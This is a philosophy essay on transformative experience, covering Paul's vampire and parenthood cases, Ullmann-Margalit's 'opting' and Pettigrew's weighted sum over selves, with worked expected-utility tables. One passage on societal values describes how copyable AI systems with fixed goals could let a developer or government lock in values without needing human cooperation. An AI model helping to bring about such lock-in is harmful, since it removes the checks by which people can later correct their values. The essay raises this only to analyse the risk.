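# Transformative experience and choosing value changes that cannot be evaluated in advance

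## What it means to choose a change one cannot evaluate

A transformative experience teaches a person something she could learn only by having it, and changes her core values or preferences. Becoming a parent is the standard example, and emigration, war, religious conversion and serious illness are other candidates. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the term this meaning in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she built on David Lewis's work on what experience teaches and Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of decisions so large that they change the person who makes them. Philosophers have since argued about whether anyone can rationally choose such an experience.

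*Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of Paul's (2014) book on the subject, presents her best-known illustration, an imagined one-time offer to become a vampire. The bite is quick and painless, and the new life brings new senses and great strength. Modern vampires drink only animal blood, which removes the obvious moral objection. The person's friends have all accepted and recommend it, but they say they cannot explain the life to a human. Their advice helps less than one might expect, because they now judge by vampire preferences that the human deciding does not share.

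Someone who accepts the bite learns what it is like to be a vampire, which nobody can learn any other way. Paul calls this an epistemic transformation. The new vampire also comes to care about different things. Paul calls such a change in a person's core values, preferences or goals a personal transformation.

One kind of transformation can occur without the other. In a talk for the website Edge, Paul illustrates epistemic transformation with durian, a fruit that some people call ambrosia and others find repulsive. No description conveys the taste to someone who has never tried it, but eating it doesn't change a person's values. A case from Derek Parfit, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes close to the reverse. A young Russian socialist stands to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He can describe the man he may become well enough, which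 is why he tells his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses those ideals.

Parenthood usually involves both new knowledge and a change in values. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that a first child brings an attachment, an exhaustion and a bodily upheaval that nobody can predict from babysitting or from other people's children, and that for most parents the experience also replaces some core preferences. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, lists as an open empirical question whether the new knowledge has to come before the change in values or can come at the same time. Parenthood doesn't transform everybody, so whether it counts as transformative depends on the person. Elizabeth Harman objected that someone who has largely raised a younger sibling already has evidence of what being a parent is like, and Paul answered that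 such a person may have gone through the transformation earlier.

### What each change does to the sum

Both kinds of transformation are a problem for the standard theory of rational choice, which is based on expected utility. Under this theory, a person gives each possible outcome of an option a value and a probability, multiplies the two, and adds up the products. She does this for every option and chooses the one with the highest total. Paul asks only that she be able to approximate the values, since no real person calculates them exactly.

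Suppose a woman who has no children and likes her life that way thinks there is a 0.7 chance that family life would go well for her. The values in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Value by her present values | Value by the values she would have as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a child, and family life goes well | 0.7 | 4 | 10 |
| Has a child, and family life goes badly | 0.3 | −6 | 0 |
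| Has no child | 1 | 3 | 2 |

By her present values, having a child has an expected utility of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = 1 and remaining childless has a utility of 3, so she should remain childless.

Epistemic transformation means the woman cannot assign the 4 and the −6 in advance. She might still get her 0.7 from surveys of parents, but Paul is concerned with what she calls subjective value, the value an outcome has for a person through what living it is like. If the woman cannot know what it is like, she has no grounds for writing down 4 rather than 40. In the Edge talk, Paul describes the utility of such an outcome as "not defined" for the person choosing. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014), a post on the mathematical philosophy blog M-Phi, gives the example of someone who has never eaten Vegemite, the Australian spread, and so lacks access to part of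 her own utility function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome for her.

Personal transformation can prevent a choice even when all the probabilities and utilities are known. By the values the woman would have as a parent, having a child scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and a childless life scores only 2, which reverses the recommendation based on her current values. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, describes the difficulty as how to mediate between conflicting sets of values, which expected utility theory does not address. More information about parenthood would not help her, because she already knows both sets of utilities and lacks a reason to use one rather than the other.

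The woman will come to judge by the right-hand column only if she has the child. If she does, she will probably look back and approve of her decision. If she does not, she will go on judging by the left-hand column and approve of that decision instead. Endorsement, meaning approval of a change in one's values, can come before the change, after it, or at each step along the way. In this example, later approval would follow either decision, so it alone cannot show which decision was better.

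Paul concludes that people who decide whether to have a child by imagining how each life would feel cannot choose rationally either way. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover who they will become. Much of the later literature disputes her conclusion, and a good part of that dispute is about how much the chooser actually knows.

### Three depths of ignorance

Not knowing how an outcome will feel is the shallowest kind of ignorance, and on its own it need not stop anyone from choosing well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience, but nobody can say what it is like. A person can reasonably decide to look because she knows the experience will be good, even though she doesn't know how it will feel. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration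 of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, makes a similar point about vampires. If an experience has value for a person because she will like it, she needs to know only that she will like vampire life to know that it would have value for her. Paul replies to arguments of this type that such a person no longer chooses on the basis of what the experience is like. That seems correct, but it is an objection to how she chooses, and it does not show that she cannot know the experience's value.

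At a deeper level of ignorance, a person may not know how much she will value the outcome, or even whether she will like it. Durian is an example, since people who have tried it disagree about whether it is good. Bykvist considers this a different and less severe problem than having no access to the value at all, because a person can divide her confidence among several hypotheses about how much she will like or dislike the result. The vampire case involves little ignorance of this kind. The friends are all glad they became vampires, so the human has strong evidence that she would be glad too. The remaining question is whether a vampire's gladness should count in a human's decision.

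In the most extreme cases, a person cannot even list the values she might come to hold. Paul sets this possibility aside in her 2015 paper, where she assumes for simplicity that the chooser can list all the relevant possibilities. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) think this simplification leaves out what makes the cases unusual. They point out that decision theory was made for the everyday situation of not knowing which of several known outcomes will occur. On their reading, a transformative choice involves not knowing what the possible outcomes are. They add a column to the usual table of options and events, headed with two question marks, for whatever the chooser suspects she has left out.

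Their examples show two ways a list can turn out to be incomplete. A new parent may discover a degree of tiredness that she had never considered, one that still lets her function reasonably well, which adds a possibility to the list. Or she may realise that her child's sociability affects how much she enjoys going out together, which splits an old possibility into finer ones. Bykvist calls knowing that one has such gaps "awareness of unawareness", and gives the example of future scientific discoveries that nobody yet has the concepts to describe.

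Steele and Stefánsson do not think that the extra column makes rational choice impossible. Roughly, they advise a person to value an outcome now at the average of the values she might give it if she were better informed, weighted by their probabilities. This advice covers only future values that she can already entertain, while the column also covers those she cannot, and they accept that their principle may rarely apply. For the values she cannot entertain, they rely on experience with similar decisions. Someone who has changed careers before, for example, has some idea of how good or bad the surprises tend to be.

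That is a fair answer for careers, and probably for parenthood, where millions of people have reported how their priorities shifted. It is much weaker for unprecedented changes. A twelfth-century abbot listing everything his successors might care about would not have included data privacy, because the relevant kind of data did not exist. Such deep ignorance is normal when the question concerns values over centuries, and results about durian or the mystery box do not apply there without further argument.

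### From one life to a society's values

Some of the same problems arise when the chooser is a government or a whole society. *Epistemically feasible choice*, the University of Queensland's description of a research project by the economist John Quiggin and Paul, groups decisions about marriage and childbearing with environmental policy and science funding. In all of them, people have to decide without being fully aware of the possibilities or understanding consequences they have yet to experience. A society that shapes its future values has a harder task than the prospective vampire in one respect, because it has no friends who have already changed to ask. Most of those who will live with the result are also other people rather than the choosers' later selves.

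The extreme case is value lock-in, in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can change it. Past rulers and religious movements have often sought something like this, but rulers die, heirs reinterpret what they inherit, and every regime has depended on officials and soldiers who might stop believing in it. Powerful AI could weaken those checks. Engineers can copy an AI system exactly, including its goals, and whoever controlled a system able to do the work of an administration and an army would not need to keep other people persuaded. It is uncertain whether such systems could hold their goals steady for very long periods. If they could, a developer or a government might bring about lock-in, deliberately or through carelessness.

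What would be wrong with lock-in depends in part on what moral values are. A moral realist believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so for her a change of values can be a discovery or a mistake, and lock-in might preserve mistakes permanently. A moral anti-realist believes that no moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes, so she cannot say that later values come closer to such truths. She can appeal to people's present attitudes, their later attitudes, or their idealised values, which are what they would value after some specified process of learning and reflection. Reflection here includes gathering facts, listening to objections, trying out a way of life and noticing that two convictions conflict.

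She can also appeal to meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes has one. So does Parfit's young Russian, who wants to remain a socialist after he receives his inheritance. Someone else may want her values to keep developing in directions she cannot now predict, and locking in her current values would frustrate that wish. Anti-realism gives no reason to favor her meta-preference over the Russian's, or his over hers.

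Individuals and societies both face the question of whether anyone can rationally endorse a change of values that she cannot foresee, and whether the answer helps or hurts the case for keeping values open. Even if the answer is no, that is not clearly a reason to hold on to current values, because fixing them is also a decision, and those who make it do not know what they are giving up. The vampire story is an imperfect guide here because Paul stipulates that the offer will never come again, which makes refusing as final as accepting. A society that leaves its values open today can often still fix them later, but its values may drift in the meantime, and the people who eventually decide may no longer want what their predecessors were trying to protect.

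## The view that such changes cannot be chosen on their merits

Paul's claim that nobody can rationally choose a transformative experience applies only to people who decide by asking what each life would be like to live. She takes this to be the usual approach in affluent Western societies. Bykvist notes in his 2015 review of her book that she accepts some ordinary reasons for life-changing decisions, such as refusing to join a war because it is unjust, or becoming a doctor to cure the illness that killed one's sister, though she sets these reasons aside.

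### Paul's three premises

Paul starts from the view that a person chooses rationally only if she works out the value of each outcome before she acts, using values that she can find in her own mind and support with evidence. Villiger (2024), in an overview also called *Transformative Experience*, points out that other users of decision theory require less. Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, and count the choices as rational if the preferences are consistent with one another. Another test is only whether the chosen option had the highest expected utility. By that test, a woman who decides to try for a baby if it rains on her next birthday chooses rationally, as long as having a baby happens to be her best option. Paul's stricter standard seems right for her purpose, because someone who is still deciding wants guidance, and neither of the looser tests provides it.

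Paul's second premise is that the person needs to know the subjective value of each outcome. She grants that moral and other values matter too, but thinks they cannot settle the question alone, because what a life is like might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. Villiger defends her, while several other philosophers reply that people can often decide well enough on the values they do know. The critics have the better case when the known reasons are strong. For example, the future doctor has little reason to expect that medicine will feel so terrible that curing the illness would not be worth it.

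The third premise is that a person can learn the subjective value of an outcome only by imagining herself living it, and that she can imagine only kinds of experience she has already had. In her Edge talk, Paul supports this with the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who grows up in a black and white room and reads everything scientists know about color. When Mary first sees a red fire engine, she still learns what it is like to see red. Paul then describes a man who has been deaf from birth, has built much of his life around the Deaf community, and is considering a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear. He can read about sound and question people who have the implant, but careful thought will not enable him to imagine hearing.

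If all three premises are true, the deaf man cannot assign a value to life with the implant and so cannot compare it with his present life. He might still choose in some other way, as Paul says in *Becoming a Vampire*. The obvious alternative is to rely on general facts about how people respond to the experience, which she finds an unsatisfying way to decide something so personal.

### Learning the value from other people

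Critics have mostly attacked the third premise. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that a person can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Their simple example is a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more serious case from Rachel McKinnon. Many trans people suffer from severe depression before they transition and are at risk of suicide. Such a person may have no idea what life after transition will be like, but can know that the present is bad enough to make the change reasonable.

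Elizabeth Harman questions whether people are so ignorant. Besides her example of the older sibling, she argues that watching a close friend or relative become a parent provides some evidence of what parenthood is like. Krishnamurthy adds babysitting and raising a cat as sources of evidence, and Sharadin points out that new parents typically lose sleep and money, hardships that philosophy graduate students already know well. Kind thinks imagination is a matter of degree, so someone with a good imagination could start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood.

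Paul replies to Harman that people with enough similar experience have already undergone the transformation. This is consistent, but it means that Paul's argument applies to fewer people. She concedes more in the afterword to her book, where, as Bykvist reports, she says it is more plausible that only some features of an experience affect its subjective value. If so, a woman who has known exhaustion and has been devoted to somebody vulnerable may be able to estimate roughly what parenthood would be worth to her, even though much about it would still surprise her. Bykvist finds it unclear how much of the original argument is left. Probably not much is left in the case of parenthood, but the deaf man has no comparable experience from which to make an estimate.

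He could ask people who have the implant, but their experience may not be a good guide to his. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this problem with an example based on the work of the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who will decline one is wrong to put her own chances at 50 percent, and a woman who has not yet decided does not know which figure applies to her. Similarly, people who report on parenthood or life with an implant may differ from the person asking in ways nobody has noticed. That is a good reason to be less confident. But patients who look up the success rate of an operation have the same problem, and nobody concludes that they cannot choose rationally.

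Paul has a further reply, which applies even if testimony is reliable. She thinks a choice about one's own life should be authentic, meaning that the person assigns the values herself, from her own point of view. Villiger explains that even if someone miraculously knew the exact subjective value of an outcome without having imagined it, a choice based on that knowledge would not be authentic.

Paul's example is Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy and fulfilled. Sally then reads research suggesting that she would be better off without children, and remains childless for that reason alone. Paul calls this choice "bizarre" and thinks Sally has given up her autonomy in order to be rational. Bykvist disagrees, arguing that if Sally wanted a child because she expected it to make her happy, she is still pursuing her own goal and has learned more about how to reach it.

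If Sally wanted a child for its own sake, it would be odd for her to give up that wish because of a finding about average happiness. But her mistake would be to act on a value that was never her main concern, and she could avoid it without imagining what parenthood is like. A person may reasonably care about authenticity in Paul's sense, but a choice that lacks it can still be rational, and if the evidence is good, she may well end up with the life that suits her better.

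### The lack of a fixed standpoint

These objections mostly concern Paul's first problem, that the person cannot know what the new life would be like. Paul's second problem is that the values by which the person judges will change. Paul describes the two as connected, because a person who does not know what the experience is like does not know how it will change her preferences, and so cannot tell how she will value anything else afterwards. This uncertainty can extend to the moral and other reasons that Paul set aside. For example, someone who becomes a doctor for her sister's sake may later care about other things.

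The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had identified this second problem decades earlier. Her essay *Opting*, written for the 1984/85 yearbook of the Wissenschaftskolleg, a research institute in Berlin, compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Small decisions are those in which nothing favors one option over another, such as taking a candy from a bowl of identical ones. She calls making the large ones opting. A person who opts knows that her decision will transform the core of her beliefs and desires and that she cannot take it back. She also continues to measure how her life has gone against the option she rejected. One example is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne to marry the woman he loved.

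Ullmann-Margalit imagines someone who opts as carefully as possible. This person collects all the relevant facts, makes sure that her desires are consistent, and chooses the option she expects to satisfy them best. Afterwards she has different beliefs and desires, and she and others use these to assess whether her further actions are rational. Ullmann-Margalit calls the beliefs and desires used in this way a person's "rationality base". Opting replaces one rationality base with another, and the person has to choose using the old one.

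Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes opting from ordinary learning, which also changes what people believe. Decision theorists have rules for ordinary learning. Given a person's old probabilities and the new ones for whatever she has just observed, they can calculate what all her other probabilities should now be. The new beliefs are predictable and keep the structure of the old. Ullmann-Margalit argues that opting changes how a person arrives at her probabilities and values, including what she notices and what she treats as evidence. So many of her beliefs and desires change at once that she cannot derive the new set from the old or know in advance what it will be.

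An anecdote in Ullmann-Margalit's later version of the essay, *Big Decisions* (2006), shows why this last claim is too strong as a general rule. She had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child and became boring, much as he had predicted, but he was happy. He had foreseen the change well enough that better information would not have helped him. His difficulty was that he had a meta-preference against acquiring the preferences of a boring parent, but approved of those preferences once he had them. Ullmann-Margalit asks whether he decided correctly, but also "Who is asking?" and on whose behalf anyone could answer.

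Some decision theorists reply that a rational person acts on the preferences she has at the time. By that rule, the man should have remained childless. The rule is clear, but it needs a defense, because the preferences he had when he decided would last only a short time, while those he acquired might last the rest of his life. Another response is to treat the later self as someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Chan applies this idea to Pascal's Wager, the argument that a nonbeliever should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite happiness. If faith would turn the nonbeliever into a different person in the sense that matters for self-interest, the happiness would go to somebody else. That may fit a sudden and total conversion, but it hardly fits the boring father, who presumably kept most of his memories and friendships.

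### Smaller and more reversible steps

Ullmann-Margalit argued that no one can opt optimally, but she did not conclude that people who opt are irrational. People sometimes use "rational" to mean optimal, but they can also mean reasonable, or no more than "non-mad". She left open whether anyone can opt reasonably, though she suggested trying to do so by breaking the decision into smaller steps that the person can reverse. A woman unsure about marrying a man can live with him first. A scholar with an offer from a university in a country she has never visited can ask to teach there for a term, and then perhaps spend a year there with her family. By the time she has to decide for good, the decision may be an ordinary one.

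Ullmann-Margalit accepts that a trial is not always possible. There is no trial version of the vampire's bite, and looking after a friend's baby for a month is at best a partial trial of parenthood. Where a trial is possible, the person does not need to predict her future values, only to be able to stop if she dislikes what she finds.

Her ability to stop is less certain than it seems. Ullmann-Margalit uses "drifting" for a series of small decisions that turn out to have determined the course of someone's life, although the person never saw any of them as important. She quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that gradual commitment can lock people into a career or a marriage that they never definitely decided on. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes love in similar terms. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor a dinner after that transforms anybody, but the sum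 of such steps over several decades does.

Taking small steps knowingly is better than drifting, but it carries the same risk. After a year abroad, the scholar knows more about life there, but the year may also have changed the values by which she judges it. If she then decides to stay, it is hard to tell how much she has learned that the life is good and how much she has simply come to like it. It might help her to write down beforehand what would make her return, or to consult friends who knew her before she left. A society that changes its values step by step has the same difficulty. Its laws may allow it to reverse a change, but its voters may no longer want to.

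### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution, which she calls revelation, is that a person should ask whether she wants to discover what living as a vampire is like, instead of asking how good it would be. She can know whether she wants the discovery even though she cannot know how good the life would be. McQueen's *Choosing to be changed* gives the example of Julia, a doctor from a small English town who is thinking of working in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. On Paul's view, it is rational for Julia to go if she values finding out what the work is like and how it will change her.

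On Paul's view, Julia has to want the discovery for its own sake, whether it brings joy or suffering, including the discovery of what her new preferences will be. If she stays at home, she has to prefer not to find out. Expecting the work in Syria to be fulfilling would not count as a reason to go, because Paul thinks she cannot predict this. Many people do not care about discovery in this way. Bykvist says he is one of them, and he doubts that this makes him irrational.

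In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen accepts that such discoveries have some value but thinks it is far too small to decide the matter. He imagines choosing whether to have a child and assigns invented values to the possible results. Finding out what it is like to be the child's parent is worth 10, and finding out what it is like to remain childless is worth 5. Whichever he chooses, he counts the value of the discovery he misses as a loss.

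| Option | Value of discovery | Value of the life itself |
|---|---|---|
| Has a child | 10 − 5 = 5 | Somewhere between −100 and 100 |
| Has no child | 5 − 10 = −5 | Somewhere between 20 and 60 |

Discovery gives having the child a 10-point advantage. That would change the decision only if life as a parent were worse than life without a child by less than 10 points. Kauppinen has no idea whether it is, since the value of life as a parent could lie anywhere in a range of 200 points. Choosing on the basis of discovery therefore ignores most of what is at stake. He compares it to becoming a vampire because one likes to stay out all night. He adds that Paul has told him she does not fully endorse the claim that revelation is enough by itself.

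The table also illustrates a point that Kauppinen credits to a referee, that a person who declines the new experience will make discoveries too. Someone who remains childless, for example, will find out what it is like to grow old without children. Paul tends to write as if such a person keeps the life he already knows. Because both options bring discoveries, a general wish for discovery does not favor either one.

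Villiger summarizes several other objections. One is that Paul holds that the unknown subjective value of an outcome might outweigh the moral and other values a person knows, but has not explained why it might not also outweigh the value of discovery. Another, from a group of critics that includes the philosopher Agnes Callard, is that revelation does not help a person choose between two transformative options. Suppose Julia has to choose between Syria and having a child. Both would change her and teach her something she cannot learn any other way. Paul could answer that Julia may be more curious about one of them. That is possible, but Julia would presumably be more curious about parenthood because something about it already attracts her, and that attraction would then explain much of her choice. Callard's theory of aspiration starts from such a partial grasp of a new value.

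Revelation is least convincing as a reason when the choice burdens other people. McQueen argues that a person's reasons for a transformative choice should often be acceptable to those it directly affects. Julia could tell a worried partner that she is a doctor and that people in Syria need doctors. She would find it much harder to justify leaving by saying she wants to find out who she will become. Kauppinen similarly says that nobody should have a child in order to learn whether they love or hate parenthood. Paul's book also discusses deaf parents deciding whether to get a cochlear implant for their deaf child. The child would undergo most of the transformation, so the parents' wish to discover something about themselves would be a poor reason for either choice.

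Governments and AI developers are more like these parents than like Julia. Ullmann-Margalit explicitly excludes decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war, and Paul also writes about people who choose for themselves. Someone might still argue that humanity should leave its values open to discover what it would come to care about. Kauppinen's objection also applies to that argument. The discovery might be worth something, but very little compared with how well or badly people would live under the new values. Anyone who wants to keep values open needs a better reason, such as that later generations are likely to judge better or that they have a right to decide for themselves.

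### The kinds of ignorance the argument covers

Paul's argument is mainly about the shallowest kind of ignorance, not knowing how an outcome will feel. It is fairly weak there, because someone who cannot imagine an outcome can rely instead on good evidence that they will value it.

Paul has a stronger case when a person does not know how much she will value the outcome, or whether she will like it at all. Even then, the argument works only if she has no useful evidence from similar experiences or from people like her. If she has some evidence, she can calculate with uncertain values, as many of Paul's critics recommend. The deaf man cannot imagine hearing, but he probably has some evidence because he can ask others how the implant changed their lives.

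Paul's argument assumes a complete list of the values a person might come to hold. When the person cannot make such a list, the argument does not strictly apply, but Ullmann-Margalit's does. She exaggerates when she says that people who opt can never know their new rationality base, but her description fits changes that nobody has been through before, including most changes in a society's values over several centuries. Her advice to take small steps is still useful in such cases, as long as people remain able and willing to turn back.

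The boring father's problem was a conflict between his old and new preferences, not ignorance. Similarly, even a society that could predict its future values perfectly would have to decide whether to judge them by its present values or by the new ones.

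## The view that such changes can be weighed like other risks

Many of Paul's critics think transformative choices involve a lot of uncertainty, but no special kind. A woman who does not know how much she would value being a parent could treat her future reaction as one more unknown, like the success of an operation. Villiger attributes a view of this kind to Isaacs, who thinks a person needs only her current preferences to choose rationally. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, note that Paul's conclusion depends on what she regards as her culture's model of rational decision-making.

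### Probabilities for one's own reactions

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) explains how to calculate expected utility when you don't know how you will react to an outcome. He writes that he has struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. If he treats "being a parent" as a single outcome, he cannot assign it a value, because he does not know how much he would value it. He therefore splits it into several outcomes, such as "being a parent and valuing it at 10" and "being a parent and valuing it at 3". He knows the value of each, because the description includes it. He does not know which of them would come about, but expected utility theory can deal with that uncertainty.

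Pettigrew illustrates this with invented figures in which 10 percent of parents value parenthood at 10, 60 percent value it at 3, and 30 percent value it at −12. If he uses these percentages as his own probabilities, adopting has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8. The result is negative, even though 70 percent of parents give parenthood a positive value, because the others dislike it so much. He should adopt if he values a childless life at less than −0.8 on the same scale.

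Paul's objection about authenticity applies here too. As Pettigrew understands it, someone who decides in this way resembles a person who settles a moral question by adopting the majority's opinion. He replies that a prospective parent asks other parents because their reactions are evidence of how he would react, whereas people who defer to the majority do not usually think its opinion tells them what they themselves believe. This seems a good answer, provided the parents he asks are enough like him.

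### Which group the chooser belongs to

Sarah Moss thinks the chooser often cannot tell whether they are. Her epidural example, described earlier, rests on her general theory that a probabilistic belief can count as knowledge, much as an ordinary belief can, and that a person has a reason to act on a probability only if she knows it.

Pettigrew illustrates the theory with his own chance of dying. About 0.7 percent of living people die within a year, so a stranger might estimate his chance at that figure. But he was 35 when he wrote this, and the figure for 35-year-olds may be quite different. Until the stranger can rule that out, she does not know the probability, even if her estimate happens to be right. A prospective parent has the same difficulty. Pettigrew could look at the figures for all parents, for gay fathers, for adoptive parents, or for parents with as much help from family and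 friends as he would have. Moss accepts rough statistics for trivial choices, such as whether to put Marmite or Vegemite on toast, but not when so much is at stake.

A person who knows only a range of probabilities needs another rule for choosing. Suppose Pettigrew, who describes himself as moderately anxious, suspects that anxious people find parenthood harder. He thinks the figures for anxious people are either the same as everyone's or worse, with 50 percent valuing parenthood at −12, 40 percent at 3 and 10 percent at 10. Adopting then has an expected utility of −0.8 on the first set of figures and −3.8 on the second. If he values a childless life at −2, adopting is better on the first set and worse on the second. A permissive rule allows any option that is best on at least one set, so he may adopt or remain childless. A strict rule allows only an option that is best on both sets, so it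 allows neither.

Pettigrew agrees with Moss that copying the figure for all parents would be a mistake. He instead includes the uncertainty about groups in the calculation. If he considers the two sets of figures equally likely, adopting has an expected utility of −2.3, and he should narrowly decide against it. He thinks such an estimate can be justified without amounting to knowledge, and that knowledge is too strict a requirement. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella might know that the chance of rain is at least 50 percent. Pettigrew argues that she would be at least as well placed if she instead had good evidence, short of knowledge, that the chance is at least 90 percent.

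Pettigrew's reply works when a person has some idea of which traits matter and how much, but the result can still depend on a guess. If he thought the worse figures only half as likely as the others, adopting would have an expected utility of −1.8, and he should adopt.

### Why later gladness is not enough

These calculations estimate how much a person will value a new life once she has it, but they don't determine what she should do if she values that life differently now. One simple rule is to do whatever she will later be glad she did. People often reason this way when they make themselves go for a run, and it seems sensible enough.

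Elizabeth Harman examined such reasoning in 2009, using cases in which it goes wrong, including one about a young woman deciding whether to become pregnant. Pettigrew describes a related case. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that will clear up within three months. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits, she will have a different child, without that risk. Deborah knows that if she conceives now, she will love her child and would not exchange that child for any other. She will therefore be glad she did not wait, but that would be a bad reason to conceive now.

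Deborah's later gladness would be reasonable, since parents have good reason to be glad that their own children exist. But she does not have that reason yet, because neither child exists. She would also be glad if she waited, so the rule approves both options, even though all the reasons she has now favor waiting.

Pettigrew objects that the rule ignores what the person values now and compares her possible futures in the wrong way. He illustrates the second objection with a reader who has no current preference between a bleak novel and a light one. If she reads the bleak one, she will value having read it at 3 and having read the light one instead at 1. If she reads the light one, she will value having read it at 8 and having read the bleak one instead at 5. She will be glad of her choice either way, but she will value the result at 8 if she chooses the light novel and at only 3 if she chooses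 the bleak one. Her gladness shows only that she considers the result better than the alternative, and she could do so even if she considered both poor.

In other cases no option satisfies the rule. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, so she would then think the book was not good enough and wish she had not written it. If she does not write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had written it.

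*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses a similar problem in public policy. A nudge is a measure that steers people toward a choice without forbidding the others. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the idea popular, proposed testing nudges by whether the people affected approve of them by their own judgment. Paul and Sunstein have since pointed out that some nudges lead people into experiences that change their values, so these people may approve of the nudge afterwards only because it changed them. A government that changed its citizens' values enough could get almost anything to pass this test.

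### A weighted sum over selves

If later gladness cannot settle the choice, a person might look for some other single set of values to choose by. Pettigrew considers and rejects several. She could choose whatever will best satisfy her future self, but that gives too little weight to what she cares about now. She could follow her meta-preferences, such as a wish to become more easygoing, but he thinks this lets them override everything else she values. Or she could use the objectively correct values, but he finds it implausible that there is an objective standard precise enough to decide, for example, between police work and conservation work.

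He proposes instead that she make the decision on behalf of all her selves, past, present and future, much as a chair might act for a committee whose members disagree. He applies this to himself, and has written that he should choose as a "corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. The value of an option *a* is:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × Σᵢ w(s, i) × U(s, i, a)

Here *s* is one way her life might go if she chooses *a*, including how her values would develop. P(s | a) is the probability she now gives to that life. U(s, i, a) is how much her self at time *i* in that life values living it, and w(s, i) is the weight given to that self. Within each possible life, the weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. To evaluate an option, she averages her selves' values within each possible life using these weights, then averages the results across the possible lives using their probabilities.

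The formula uses her values from every time but only her present probabilities. Pettigrew's reason is that all her selves want accurate beliefs, so none can complain if she relies on the best evidence she now has, including evidence about what she will later believe. This reasoning does not extend to values, at least if they are not objective, because a self that loves city life could fairly complain about a decision that considered only the wishes of a self that hates it.

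Suppose a woman is deciding whether to emigrate, which would change what she cares about. She now values staying at 7 and leaving at 4. If she leaves, her later self will value having left at 9. If she stays, her later self will still value staying at 7. For simplicity, her past selves have no weight, and her later self has weight *w*.

| Option | Value to present self | Value to later self | Weighted sum |
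|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 7 | 7 | 7(1 − w) + 7w = 7 |
| Change | 4 | 9 | 4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w |

Changing is better if 4 + 5w is greater than 7, so the later self's weight, w, has to exceed 0.6. If the two selves have equal weight, changing scores 6.5 and she should stay, even though she would be happier with the changed life than she will ever be with the unchanged one. Pettigrew's main example has the same structure. Aneri is choosing between conservation work, which she values at 5, and police work, which she now values at 3 but would come to value at 10. She should join the police if her later self's weight is greater than 2/7, or about 0.29. The threshold is lower because Aneri has less to lose by her present values and more to gain by her later ones.

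The formula also allows for doubt about whether the emigrant's values will change. Suppose she gives her later self a weight of 0.8. Leaving scores 8 if her values change as expected. If they do not, she will still value life abroad at 4, so leaving scores 4. She should therefore leave only if she thinks the chance that her values will change is greater than 75 percent. Evidence about how other emigrants' values changed thus plays the same role in Pettigrew's method as evidence about how much parents value parenthood did in the earlier calculation.

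Pettigrew's formula counts how much each later self values the life she has, but not how she compares it with the life she rejected. He imagines a reader choosing between a novel about two friends and one about a large group. Whichever she reads, she will afterwards prefer to have read the one about the group. Under his formula she should still read the one about two friends, because it will leave her happy and the other will leave her sad. He acknowledges that this looks paradoxical, but the source of her regret makes it easier to accept. The book about two friends would make her think fondly of her closest friendship and want to read about a wider circle. The book about the group would remind her that her own friends are scattered.

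### Putting different selves on one scale

The threshold of 0.6 is meaningful only if the 9 and the 4 are on the same scale. Pettigrew compares the problem to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. If the later self's 9 were equivalent to 6.5 on the present self's scale, both selves would value the changed life at less than 7, and no weighting of their values would justify leaving.

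Decision theorists usually measure how much someone values an outcome by the risks she would take to get it. They look for a gamble between her best and worst outcomes that she considers exactly as good as having this outcome for certain. If that gamble gives her a 40 percent chance of the best outcome, this outcome lies 40 percent of the way from her worst to her best. The procedure places outcomes on a scale for one self, but it doesn't show whether her best outcome is worth as much to her as her later self's best outcome is to that later self.

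Economists have the same difficulty when they compare different people, and Pettigrew tests several of their solutions. One is to treat everybody's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1. He objects that, on this method, a man who kept imagining more horrible tortures would value a lemon ice cream more and more, because his worst outcome kept getting worse. Another, from the economist John Harsanyi, relies on empathy. Aneri would ask whether she would rather be her present self in one situation or her police officer self in another. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this reliably in the cases that matter most here, and Paul argues that they cannot do it at all.

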